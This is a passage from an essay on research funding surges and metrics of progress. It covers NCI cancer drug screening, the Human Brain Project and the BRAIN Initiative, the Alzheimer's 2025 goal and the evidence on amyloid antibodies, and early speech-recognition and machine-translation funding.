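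The success against leukaemia depended partly on tests in mice. In 1955 the NCI set up a national programme to find cancer drugs, which tested more than 200,000 substances in its first decade. In one of its main tests, technicians injected mice with cells from a mouse leukaemia called L1210, treated some of them with a candidate drug and compared how long the treated and untreated animals lived. A drug typically passed if the treated mice lived at least 25% longer. The test was quick, cheap and repeatable, and any laboratory could check the result.

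Critics objected that the test selected drugs for the wrong disease. Mouse leukaemia grows very fast, with nearly all of its cells dividing, so drugs that kill dividing cells work well against it. Most people with cancer have solid tumours, such as those of the lung or bowel, which usually grow more slowly and contain many resting cells. Many drugs that passed in mice failed against these tumours in people. Useful drugs could also score poorly on the test. Paclitaxel, now a standard treatment for ovarian and breast cancer, had only modest effects on mouse leukaemias. The NCI took a serious interest in it in the mid-1970s, after it worked well against a mouse melanoma.

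In about 1976 the NCI added human tumours grown in mice to its screening system. But drugs first had to pass a test on another mouse leukaemia, P388, so a drug that worked only on solid tumours would usually fail before reaching the new tests. In 1990 the institute replaced this screen with 60 types of human tumour cell grown in dishes.

The mouse test was a poor surrogate measure for solid tumours from the start, so its failure differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which people change their behaviour to score well. Its scores probably correlated strongly with a drug's value against leukaemia but weakly with the drug's value against lung cancer. More money let the NCI test more chemicals but could not correct the test's bias. In the programme's defence, it did find drugs that cure leukaemias and lymphomas, some of which also help against solid tumours, and there was no obviously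 better test in the 1950s.

### Low returns or hidden ones

In *Let's cure cancer*, Pethokoukis (2026) puts the cost of the war on cancer at $500 billion or more and calls its returns underappreciated. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the only benefit were the 1.2 million averted deaths that Goddard and colleagues attribute to treatment, the cost would be about $420,000 per death averted. US regulators typically value preventing a death at around $13 million, so the research would be worth its cost if it were responsible for just 3% of those averted deaths. But many of these patients were old and gained years rather than decades, and the calculation omits the cost of the treatments and drug companies' research spending. It therefore can't settle how large the return was, but it makes a very low one look unlikely.

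Measures of progress against cancer would also have left out some benefits. The NCI spent heavily in the 1970s on looking for viruses that cause human cancer. The search didn't find the common cause its supporters had hoped for, but the money paid for tools and knowledge that researchers later used on other problems. Frank Rauscher, who directed the NCI from 1972 to 1976 and so had an interest in a favourable verdict, wrote in a statement published by the Cancer History Project that one of the virus programme's most important legacies may be the identification of oncogenes, genes that can drive cancer when altered or overactive.

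The funding surge's effect on AIDS research is easier to check. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, two years after the first reported cases, and doctors had a drug, AZT, by 1987. Casadevall and Fang credit earlier cancer research with much of this speed, since HIV belongs to a family of viruses that cancer researchers had studied for decades. AZT itself began as a failed cancer treatment. However, chemists made AZT in 1964, and much of the work on these viruses also predates the act, so the surge accounts for only part of the speed.

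Economists have tried to measure such spillovers across the whole NIH. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes a 2019 study by Sampat, Pierre Azoulay and others. Because the NIH may give more money to fields that are already about to produce something, the study used differences in funding that depended partly on luck. Reviewers score each grant application, but each institute has its own budget, so an application that one institute funds might have missed out at another. Some research areas received windfalls this way, and the economists compared the private patents that later built on work in different areas.

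"Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting" found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies. Roughly half of the effect came from patents on diseases outside the funding institute's main area. If the same holds for cancer, counting only cancer patents would miss about half of the patents that NCI funding led to. These returns didn't require anyone to agree on a success metric beforehand, which is evidence against the strong claim that funding surges speed up progress only when there is such a metric.

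This evidence is limited because the study measured the effect of ordinary differences in funding, not of a sudden surge, when new money may go to weaker projects. A patent also isn't a health benefit, and Sampat points out that many of the health improvements the NIH seeks never appear in drug patents. A good example is the fall in smoking, which averted more cancer deaths than everything else in Goddard and colleagues' table combined.

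## Brain research projects that aimed at understanding

Cancer researchers disagree about which deaths to count, but they agree that fewer deaths would be progress. Understanding the brain is a less clearly defined goal. In 2013 the European Union and the United States each launched a large programme to pursue it. Europe's Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human brain in a computer. The American BRAIN (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) Initiative mainly funded tools and maps, which could be counted.

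### The promise to simulate a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had been building computer models of small pieces of rat brain since 2005. He became the founding director of the Human Brain Project, which he said would be able to simulate the human brain cell by cell within a decade. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes a planned model of tens of billions of neurons, joined by tens of trillions of synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another.

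The Human Brain Project's advertised budget was at least €1 billion over ten years. The EU was due to provide only about half of that, and researchers had to raise the rest from other funders, according to Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent's *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014). The project eventually received €607 million. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the EU's share at €406 million. The European Commission's assessment calls the whole €607 million EU funding, but the project's closing booklet, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partners' contributions in that total, so €406 million is probably the right figure for the EU's share.

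In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee decided to drop most of the project's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. Eighteen laboratory heads resigned. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists attacked the project's science and management in an open letter to the Commission and threatened a boycott. More than 800 eventually signed the letter. Zach Mainen, one of the critics, wrote in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project "does not have a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

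A mediation committee of 27 scientists published its report in March 2015. All but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American. They told the project to pursue fewer, concrete objectives that it could reach in the time available. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that they also wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems. The project's board had already voted to replace the executive committee. The new leaders brought back cognitive neuroscience and gradually made shared tools the main aim. The result was EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain maps and data and run models on supercomputers.

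### No agreed result would have shown understanding

If the Human Brain Project had finished its simulation on time, scientists could have checked whether the simulated neurons fired like real ones. But nobody had agreed which recordings the simulation should match, or how closely.

Even a close match would not have shown that a model was correct, because very different models can produce the same activity. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives part of a crustacean's stomach. More than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, although the strengths of their connections varied widely. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a model of one would have vastly more ways to produce the right output through the wrong mechanism.

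Even a perfect copy of the brain would be about as hard to explain as the brain itself. Researchers would still have to work out which details matter for, say, memory. Frégnac and Laurent objected that the project had no biological hypotheses for its simulations to test. They contrasted it with the genome project, which had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems.

In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. It reproduced several kinds of activity that experimenters had already recorded. Supporters saw it as a proof of concept, while some critics said it explained nothing about what the cortex does. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This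 simulation has more than 300 times as many neurons as the 2015 model, but neuroscientists still haven't agreed on what such a model must do to count as an explanation.

Leya Mohsin described the Human Brain Project as having a clear "what" but no clear "how". That is fair if the "what" was a simulation of a certain size, which anyone could check. But the project's leaders had promoted the simulation as a way to understand the brain and treat its diseases, and the project had no clear target for understanding.

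### What the closing evaluations credited

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, credited the project with one of the most complete digital atlases of the human brain, advances in computers modelled on the brain, and personalised brain models for epilepsy surgery. To build the epilepsy models, researchers combine a patient's scans with a general model to estimate where seizures start, which helps surgeons decide what to remove. A French trial with 356 patients was testing whether this improves surgery, but its results were not yet available in July 2024. This part of the project does have a usable measure of success, the number of patients who stop having seizures.

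The project also set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded nine of them, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or added data to it. These indicators measure whether people use a platform, and they could rise for years without anyone learning how the brain works. Platform use was decent but uneven. EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users when the project ended, while Pipa and colleagues found that a separate platform for hospital data had seen only limited use. The project also deserves only some of the credit for its two main brain-like computers, since both existed before 2013. Its money went largely into making them available to outside researchers and developing second versions.

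The reviewers praised the project warmly but acknowledged that the human brain "is still not fully understood". Frégnac, who was still a member, told Scientific American: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. The reviewers and critics mostly agree about what the project produced, but they judge it differently because they expected different things from it.

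Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won funding without a ridiculously ambitious goal. If he is right, the goal helped the project raise money but then made it harder to spend that money well.

### The BRAIN Initiative and its budget

The American planners, led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome, published their report in June 2014. NIH's *BRAIN 2025* set seven goals, with timelines and cost estimates:

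- Identify the brain's cell types.
- Map its circuits, from single synapses up to the whole brain.
- Record large numbers of neurons in action.
- Change neural activity to find out what causes behaviour.
- Develop theories and methods of analysis that reveal general principles.
- Study the human brain and find ways to treat its disorders.
- Combine all of this to explain perception, thought, emotion and action.

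The plan devoted the first five years mainly to technology and the next five to discovery, according to Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*. Progress toward the first three goals can be counted. The fifth and seventh goals are closest to what people usually mean by understanding, and the planners had no comparable number for them.

The NIH had put about $2.4 billion into the BRAIN Initiative by 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *What's next for the Human Genome Project*. The initiative's budgets for 2022 to 2026 add almost $2.5 billion, for a total of roughly $4.9 billion. Its planners had asked for $4.5 billion over 12 years, as R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) reported. By 2025 the initiative had received about $4.4 billion, very close to the request before adjusting for inflation, but the money came much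 less steadily than planned.

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's annual budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that part of the money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed the yearly amounts in advance. When the Cures Act money peaked in 2023, Congress cut the initiative's regular funding by $238 million, and it did not reverse that cut when the Cures Act money shrank. The budget cuts are therefore poor evidence that legislators had judged the research a failure.

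The BRAIN Initiative's budget recovered to $429 million in 2026, according to SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), but the Cures Act money ends that year. If regular funding stays flat, the initiative will have about $234 million in 2027, a third of its peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million instead. Cory Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, told The Transmitter that the earlier cut felt like "tripping just before home base". Miller may be right about the momentum, but nobody has agreed on what would count as reaching the initiative's goal.

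### Counting cells, recordings and connections

Researchers sort brain cells into types by measuring which genes are active in each cell and using software to group similar ones. In December 2023, teams funded largely by the initiative published an atlas of the whole mouse brain. It divides the cells into 34 broad classes and, at the finest level, 5,322 clusters, so the number of "cell types" depends partly on where researchers choose to stop splitting. In a November 2026 release listed by Newsroom America, the NIH announced a new atlas of millions of cells from the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement.

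The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has also grown quickly. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number recorded with electrodes had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, reaching a few hundred. Ten years later, a team at Rockefeller University used a microscope to record up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Electrodes record far fewer neurons but detect every spike, while the microscope measured each neuron only about twice a second, and a neuron can fire many times between measurements.

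The most impressive counts come from wiring maps, called connectomes. Researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 | Whole brain |
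| Adult female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 2025 | Part of 200,000 cells of all kinds | 523 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Adult male fruit fly | 2025 | About 166,000 | Not comparable | Brain and nerve cord |

The mouse map covers about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, but unlike the other maps, it includes recordings of neurons' activity. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron did with what it was connected to. Software traced most of the cells, and people had fully corrected only a small share of them when the map was published.

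These numbers are good measures of progress in mapping, and they also show how much work remains. Correcting the 2024 fly map took about 33 person-years. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as the fly, so the same effort per neuron would take more than 16,000 person-years. Better software will probably reduce that greatly, and anyone will be able to measure the reduction.

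### The roundworm's wiring and its behaviour

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a complete map of the neural connections in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The worm has only 302 neurons, arranged in nearly the same way in every individual. Four decades later, biologists still can't fully explain how these neurons produce the worm's behaviour, or reliably predict from the map what it will do next.

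One reason is that the map shows where neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, or even whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. These chemicals can change how a circuit works, for example when the worm is hungry.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the worm's wiring. Some signals passed between neurons without a synapse, and part of this signalling disappeared in mutant worms that could not release certain chemicals in the normal way.

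The worm's finished wiring map was not enough to explain how its nervous system works, but it was useful. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring and a laser that killed chosen cells to work out which neurons make a worm back away from a touch. Much of the later delay came from a lack of tools, since researchers could not record most of a worm's neurons at once until the 2010s. Supporters of the BRAIN Initiative can fairly say that it funded recording and stimulation as well as maps for this reason. Bargmann, who studies roundworms, and Marder had written in 2013 that a connectome was necessary but would not explain a circuit by itself.

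### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete wiring, complete recordings and full control over interference would be enough to understand a system. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers, because engineers know exactly how it works. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all of its wiring. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors, recorded each one, and treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours.

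They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Roughly 1,560 of these changes stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Fewer than 400 transistors mattered for some games but not others. Those that mattered only for Donkey Kong do simple jobs that aren't specific to that game, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

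Other methods worked little better. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but this revealed little about their function. A statistical analysis did pick out one real feature, the chip's clock signal. None of the methods recovered the organisation an engineer would draw, with registers, an arithmetic unit and the steps for carrying out an instruction.

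Jonas and Kording's chip experiment doesn't prove that the same methods fail on brains, where they have had real successes. Unlike a chip, a brain isn't made of thousands of identical switches, and it often keeps working after losing a few cells. Testing the chip on games also made the task harder. If they had tested single operations such as addition, disabling transistors would probably have pointed them to the circuit that adds.

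Still, it is a serious problem for anyone who expects the counts to lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data and could repeat their experiments without limit, so their difficulty lay in the analysis and the choice of questions. If neuroscience has the same difficulty, doubling the number of recorded neurons will help less than a better theory would. The initiative did fund some theory. Bader, Bingham and colleagues report in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* that dedicated grants for theories, models and mathematical methods received $65 million, about 7% of a programme on brain circuits that cost roughly $1 billion. The programme's other grants also had to include quantitative methods, so the true share is higher.

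### Maps as a foundation for later work

John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, defends gathering data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. One of the initiative's brochures modestly describes the cell atlas as a "parts list" of the human brain. Such a list doesn't explain how the brain works, but it would be hard to explain that without one. In *From Discovery to Hope*, Montojo (2026) similarly defends basic discoveries as the foundation of treatments. Montojo is not a neutral judge, having supported the initiative through private foundations for over a decade.

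The best evidence that brain maps speed up understanding comes from fruit flies. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from a map of its wiring and trained it to detect motion. They used no recordings of neurons in the training, yet the model's predictions of how individual cell types respond agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Another team used the map of the whole fly brain to predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, then confirmed many of the predictions in living flies. These studies explain particular behaviours, and researchers could not have produced the explanations so quickly without the maps.

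It is harder to say how much of this the BRAIN Initiative caused. A US intelligence research agency started the mouse project, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, paid for the original images behind the 2024 fly map. Total NIH spending on neuroscience rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, according to The Transmitter. Even at its peak, the initiative accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the total.

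The NIH's own review doesn't resolve this, because Bader and colleagues judged the circuits programme by publications, citations, media attention and how many people had marked its software as useful on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They acknowledged that these measures are incomplete. A paper can be cited often because it offers a popular tool, or because other scientists keep trying to correct it.

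The initiative is evidence against the strong form of the claim about metrics, but does not refute it. It had no agreed test of its final goal, yet it helped produce tools and maps that neuroscientists value. A defender of the strong form can reply that the money worked where the planners had found something to count. There is no good evidence on whether it worked for the goals that had no such measure.

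Some researchers now use prediction as a test. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to build "a predictive model of the human brain" from ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes while scanners record their brain activity. Researchers can hold back some of the recordings and see how well a model predicts them, which is a much clearer test than Markram's simulation had. The mouse researchers have already trained a model that predicts how neurons respond to new videos. Accurate predictions may be all a surgeon needs to plan an operation, but they are only a surrogate measure of understanding, because a model can predict well while its inner workings are as obscure as the brain's.

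## Alzheimer's research and its missed 2025 target

Unlike neuroscientists, who had no agreed test of whether they understood the brain, Alzheimer's researchers had an established way to test whether a drug worked. They also had a fast-growing budget and a 2025 deadline, but they still missed their target.

In 2011 the National Alzheimer's Project Act required the US government to draw up a plan against the disease. The following year, the Department of Health and Human Services published the *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*, whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025. *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025* (Neergaard, 2012) reported that the drugs available at the time only eased some symptoms for a while. The plan acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand what causes the disease. It included $50 million in extra research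 money for 2012 and proposed another $80 million for 2013.

Congress eventually provided far more. Under a 2014 law, the NIH tells Congress each year how much extra money it needs to meet the goal, and its first request, in 2015, was for $323 million. Funding rose by more than that every year from 2016 to 2021. Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Realizing the National Plan to Address Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, gives these NIH figures:

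| Fiscal year | NIH funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $503 million |
| 2014 | $562 million |
| 2015 | $631 million |
| 2016 | $986 million |
| 2018 | $1.9 billion |
| 2020 | $2.9 billion |
| 2022 | $3.5 billion |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion |

The figures include related dementias from 2015 onward, but the total rose by only $69 million that year, so the wider definition explains little of the growth. Adjusted for inflation, funding in 2022 was about five and a half times its 2012 level.

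The NIH spent about $30 billion on Alzheimer's research between 2012 and 2025. It spent about 60% of that in the last five years, too late for most of it to affect which drugs reached patients by the deadline. The missed target is therefore weak evidence about what the money will eventually achieve.

Researchers clearly missed the prevention half of the goal. Even the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, which campaigns for the funding, says there is no definitive answer on how to prevent dementia. The treatment half is harder to judge because the plan didn't say how much a drug had to help to count as effective. By 2025 American doctors could prescribe two drugs that slowed decline in large trials, but researchers disagree about whether patients would notice the difference.

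### Rating scales and brain scans

Most recent trials measure decline with the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 (no impairment) to 18. In the main trial of lecanemab, one of the two drugs, people started at about 3.2, and those on a placebo worsened by an average of 1.66 points over 18 months. Individuals varied by more than that, so a trial needs many people and a long time to detect a modest effect.

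Brain scans show results sooner. The brains of people with Alzheimer's contain clumps of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau. A PET scan with a radioactive tracer measures amyloid in units called centiloids. Healthy young adults typically measure about zero, and people with Alzheimer's dementia about 100. In its main trial, the other drug, donanemab, cleared amyloid in 30% of treated participants within 24 weeks.

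Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, report results for both the rating scale and amyloid. On the rating scale, the difference between drug and placebo was about 4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate). For amyloid it was about 33 times, even though only 698 of the 1,795 participants were in the scanning study. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, a trial of amyloid alone could have matched the rating scale's statistical certainty with roughly ten people (698 × (4/33)²).

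Such a sensitive measure appeals to companies and funders, but it is useful as a surrogate only if removing amyloid helps patients. Amyloid could be a by-product of the disease, or it could start damage that then continues without it. In either case, researchers could use scans to measure amyloid very precisely and still learn little about whether a drug benefits patients.

### Aducanumab's approval

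In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an antibody made by Biogen, because it removed amyloid. A year earlier, the agency had refused to accept antibody levels in place of COVID-19 cases when judging vaccines. Biogen had stopped its two large trials of aducanumab in 2019, when an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data were included, the high dose appeared to slow decline by 22% in one trial but gave no benefit in the other, although it removed a lot of amyloid in both.

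Ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against relying on the positive trial, and the other was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug through accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug improve a surrogate measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year for aducanumab. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The trial ended before it could show whether the fall in amyloid had correctly predicted a benefit.

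### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two later antibodies had better evidence. The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in July 2023 and to donanemab in July 2024, after each had slowed decline in a large trial:

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of treatment comparison | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the 18-point scale, drug | 1.21 | 1.72 |
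| Average worsening on the 18-point scale, placebo | 1.66 | 2.42 |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Amyloid reduction compared with placebo | 59 centiloids | 86 centiloids |
| Brain swelling or fluid on scans, drug group | 12.6% | 24.0% |

The donanemab trial used a different scale for its main endpoint. On that scale, the drug slowed decline by 22% among all participants and by 35% among those with less tau in their brains.

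Most people with brain swelling had no symptoms, but about 6% of all people on donanemab had swelling that caused symptoms. Investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab group to treatment, compared with one in the placebo group. About a quarter of people on lecanemab had reactions to the infusions.

If decline was steady, the placebo group in the lecanemab trial reached the treated group's 18-month score after about 13 months, so treatment delayed decline by about five months. The same calculation gives about five months for donanemab.

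### Whether patients notice the benefit

Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, argues that an individual patient would not notice such a small effect. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease*, he puts the typical benefit at around 2% of the range of the scales. Susan Kohlhaas of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK replies that there is no agreed definition of a meaningful benefit, and that families value a delay of several months.

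The donanemab investigators counted a worsening of 1 point on the 18-point scale as meaningful for someone with mild cognitive impairment, and 2 points for someone with mild dementia. The average benefit of each drug is smaller than that. But those thresholds apply to changes in one person, and an average could combine patients who benefited a lot with others who didn't benefit at all.

The dispute grew in April 2026, when Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of seven amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. In *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) called the average effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial". They also worried that side effects had shown some participants and investigators who was taking the real drug,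 which could bias the ratings. Cochrane's public summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 treated people, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Deaths did not increase overall.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that only two of the review's 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. In *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), who include the lecanemab trial's lead author, also criticised the review for combining antibodies that clear amyloid with others that don't.

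Critics of pooling are right that it dilutes the result. The pooled effect on the 18-point scale was 0.12 standard deviations, whereas a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives about 0.19 for lecanemab and 0.27 for donanemab. Still, statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. An effect that size means the average treated patient did better than about 58% of the placebo group, compared with 50% if the drug had done nothing. The objection to pooling therefore supports the claim that these drugs work, but it doesn't settle whether patients notice the benefit.

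Longer studies could show whether the drugs slow the disease or only ease its symptoms. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer's Disease*, by Andersen, Sapin and colleagues at Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, describes an extension of the main trial. People who had taken a placebo for 76 weeks switched to donanemab for another 78. These late starters should catch up with those who began earlier if the drug only eases symptoms, but stay behind if it slows the disease.

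Howard says the extension data for both drugs show no difference between early and late starters after three years. But in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*, Hoffman reports data suggesting that the benefits continue for four years, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's may last for five. The lecanemab extension had no placebo group, so the longer estimates depend on comparisons with similar people in other studies.

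### The case against relying on amyloid

Critics argue that amyloid attracted too much money partly because it was easy to measure. *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update* (Hodes, 2024), by the director of the NIH's ageing institute, lists only amyloid scans among the diagnostic tools of 2016, but includes tau scans and blood tests for 2024. A company working on amyloid could therefore show early on that its drug affected the brain, while those with other ideas had less to show investors. In 2019, more than two dozen researchers told Sharon Begley, a journalist at the news site STAT, that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had for decades made it hard to fund and publish work on alternatives.

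Some rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's unusually early. This is strong evidence that amyloid plays a part in at least some cases, so convenience can't be the whole explanation for the focus on it.

The criticism also applies more to drug companies than to the NIH surge. The NIH did not pay for the lecanemab or donanemab trials, although it supported much of the science behind them, including better brain scans. By June 2024 its ageing institute was funding 461 active dementia trials, of which 67 tested drugs and 201 studied care. It was helping to develop drugs that targeted inflammation, metabolism, blood vessels and tau as well as amyloid. The extra public money probably made the field less dependent on the amyloid hypothesis.

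Supporters reply that amyloid drugs are the first to slow decline, and that researchers learned from earlier failures how to make better ones. Chris Rowe, an Australian neurologist whom Hoffman quotes, says doses in some early trials were far too low, because only about 0.1% of an injected antibody reaches the brain. John Hardy, who helped propose the amyloid hypothesis in 1992 and has consulted for the makers of both approved drugs, told the Science Media Centre that successful therapies remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not.

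Aducanumab's negative trial is an awkward case for Hardy's rule, and sabirnetug's is now another. In *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*, Walters (2026) reported in October that the antibody lowered amyloid but failed to meet its cognitive endpoint. Its developer, Acumen, plans to abandon it. Hardy could reply that a drug must remove enough amyloid, early enough, but that would mean a fall in amyloid is not sufficient evidence that a drug works.

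The best evidence for the surrogate comes from a later analysis of the donanemab trial. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025) describes how researchers divided 1,582 participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment. Differences in amyloid accounted for 87% of the variation between the groups in decline on the 18-point scale. That figure is high partly because averaging over about 158 people per group removes most of the differences between individuals. People who ended up with little amyloid may also have had milder disease to begin with.

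Some of the most promising new results come from a drug that targets tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reported in November that people who took a 60-milligram dose of diranersen declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who started on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale, larger than in either of the main amyloid trials. But this was a phase 2 trial, and many drugs that look good at that stage fail in larger trials. Bell (2026) pointed out in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs* that it is unclear why higher doses did no better. If lowering tau is what helps patients, a dose that lowers it further should usually help more.

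Researchers could use the rating scale to find out whether a drug worked, but they didn't know what causes the disease or which drugs to try, and neither the scale nor the 2025 deadline could give them that knowledge.

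## How a benchmark revived funding for speech recognition

A field can start without a good measure of progress and acquire one later. In the 1960s, researchers who wanted computers to translate languages or recognise speech had no shared way to tell which systems were better. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for a shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

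### Pierce's two attacks

John Pierce was a senior engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 he became chairman of a committee set up to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work in ten years, according to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*.

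*Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee's report, printed the output of four recent translation systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The older sentences read better because the demonstrators had used simple or selected text, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging". It also cited a test in which people read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers 21% more slowly than human translations, with 29% lower comprehension.

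Researchers could measure translation quality in 1965, but each measurement needed a group of human readers, so they could not repeat it every time they changed a program.

Pierce still recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic work on computers and language. But Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research in the area was then aimed at full-scale translation, which the committee had just advised against. Some translation projects continued, including one at Wayne State University, according to a history by the translation company Pangeanic. The linguist Mark Liberman's claim, as retold by David Donoho, that Pierce sent American translation research "essentially to zero for decades" is therefore a little too strong.

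In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He argued that people catch only part of what they hear and guess the rest, so a machine would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English to transcribe ordinary speech. He also complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), an article named after the letter, says that Pierce's view stopped the work at Bell Labs for several years. Even some defenders of the field admitted that its experiments often had obscure results.

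### A target without an agreed test

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a speech programme against the advice of another committee led by Pierce. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to fund it for another five. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject.

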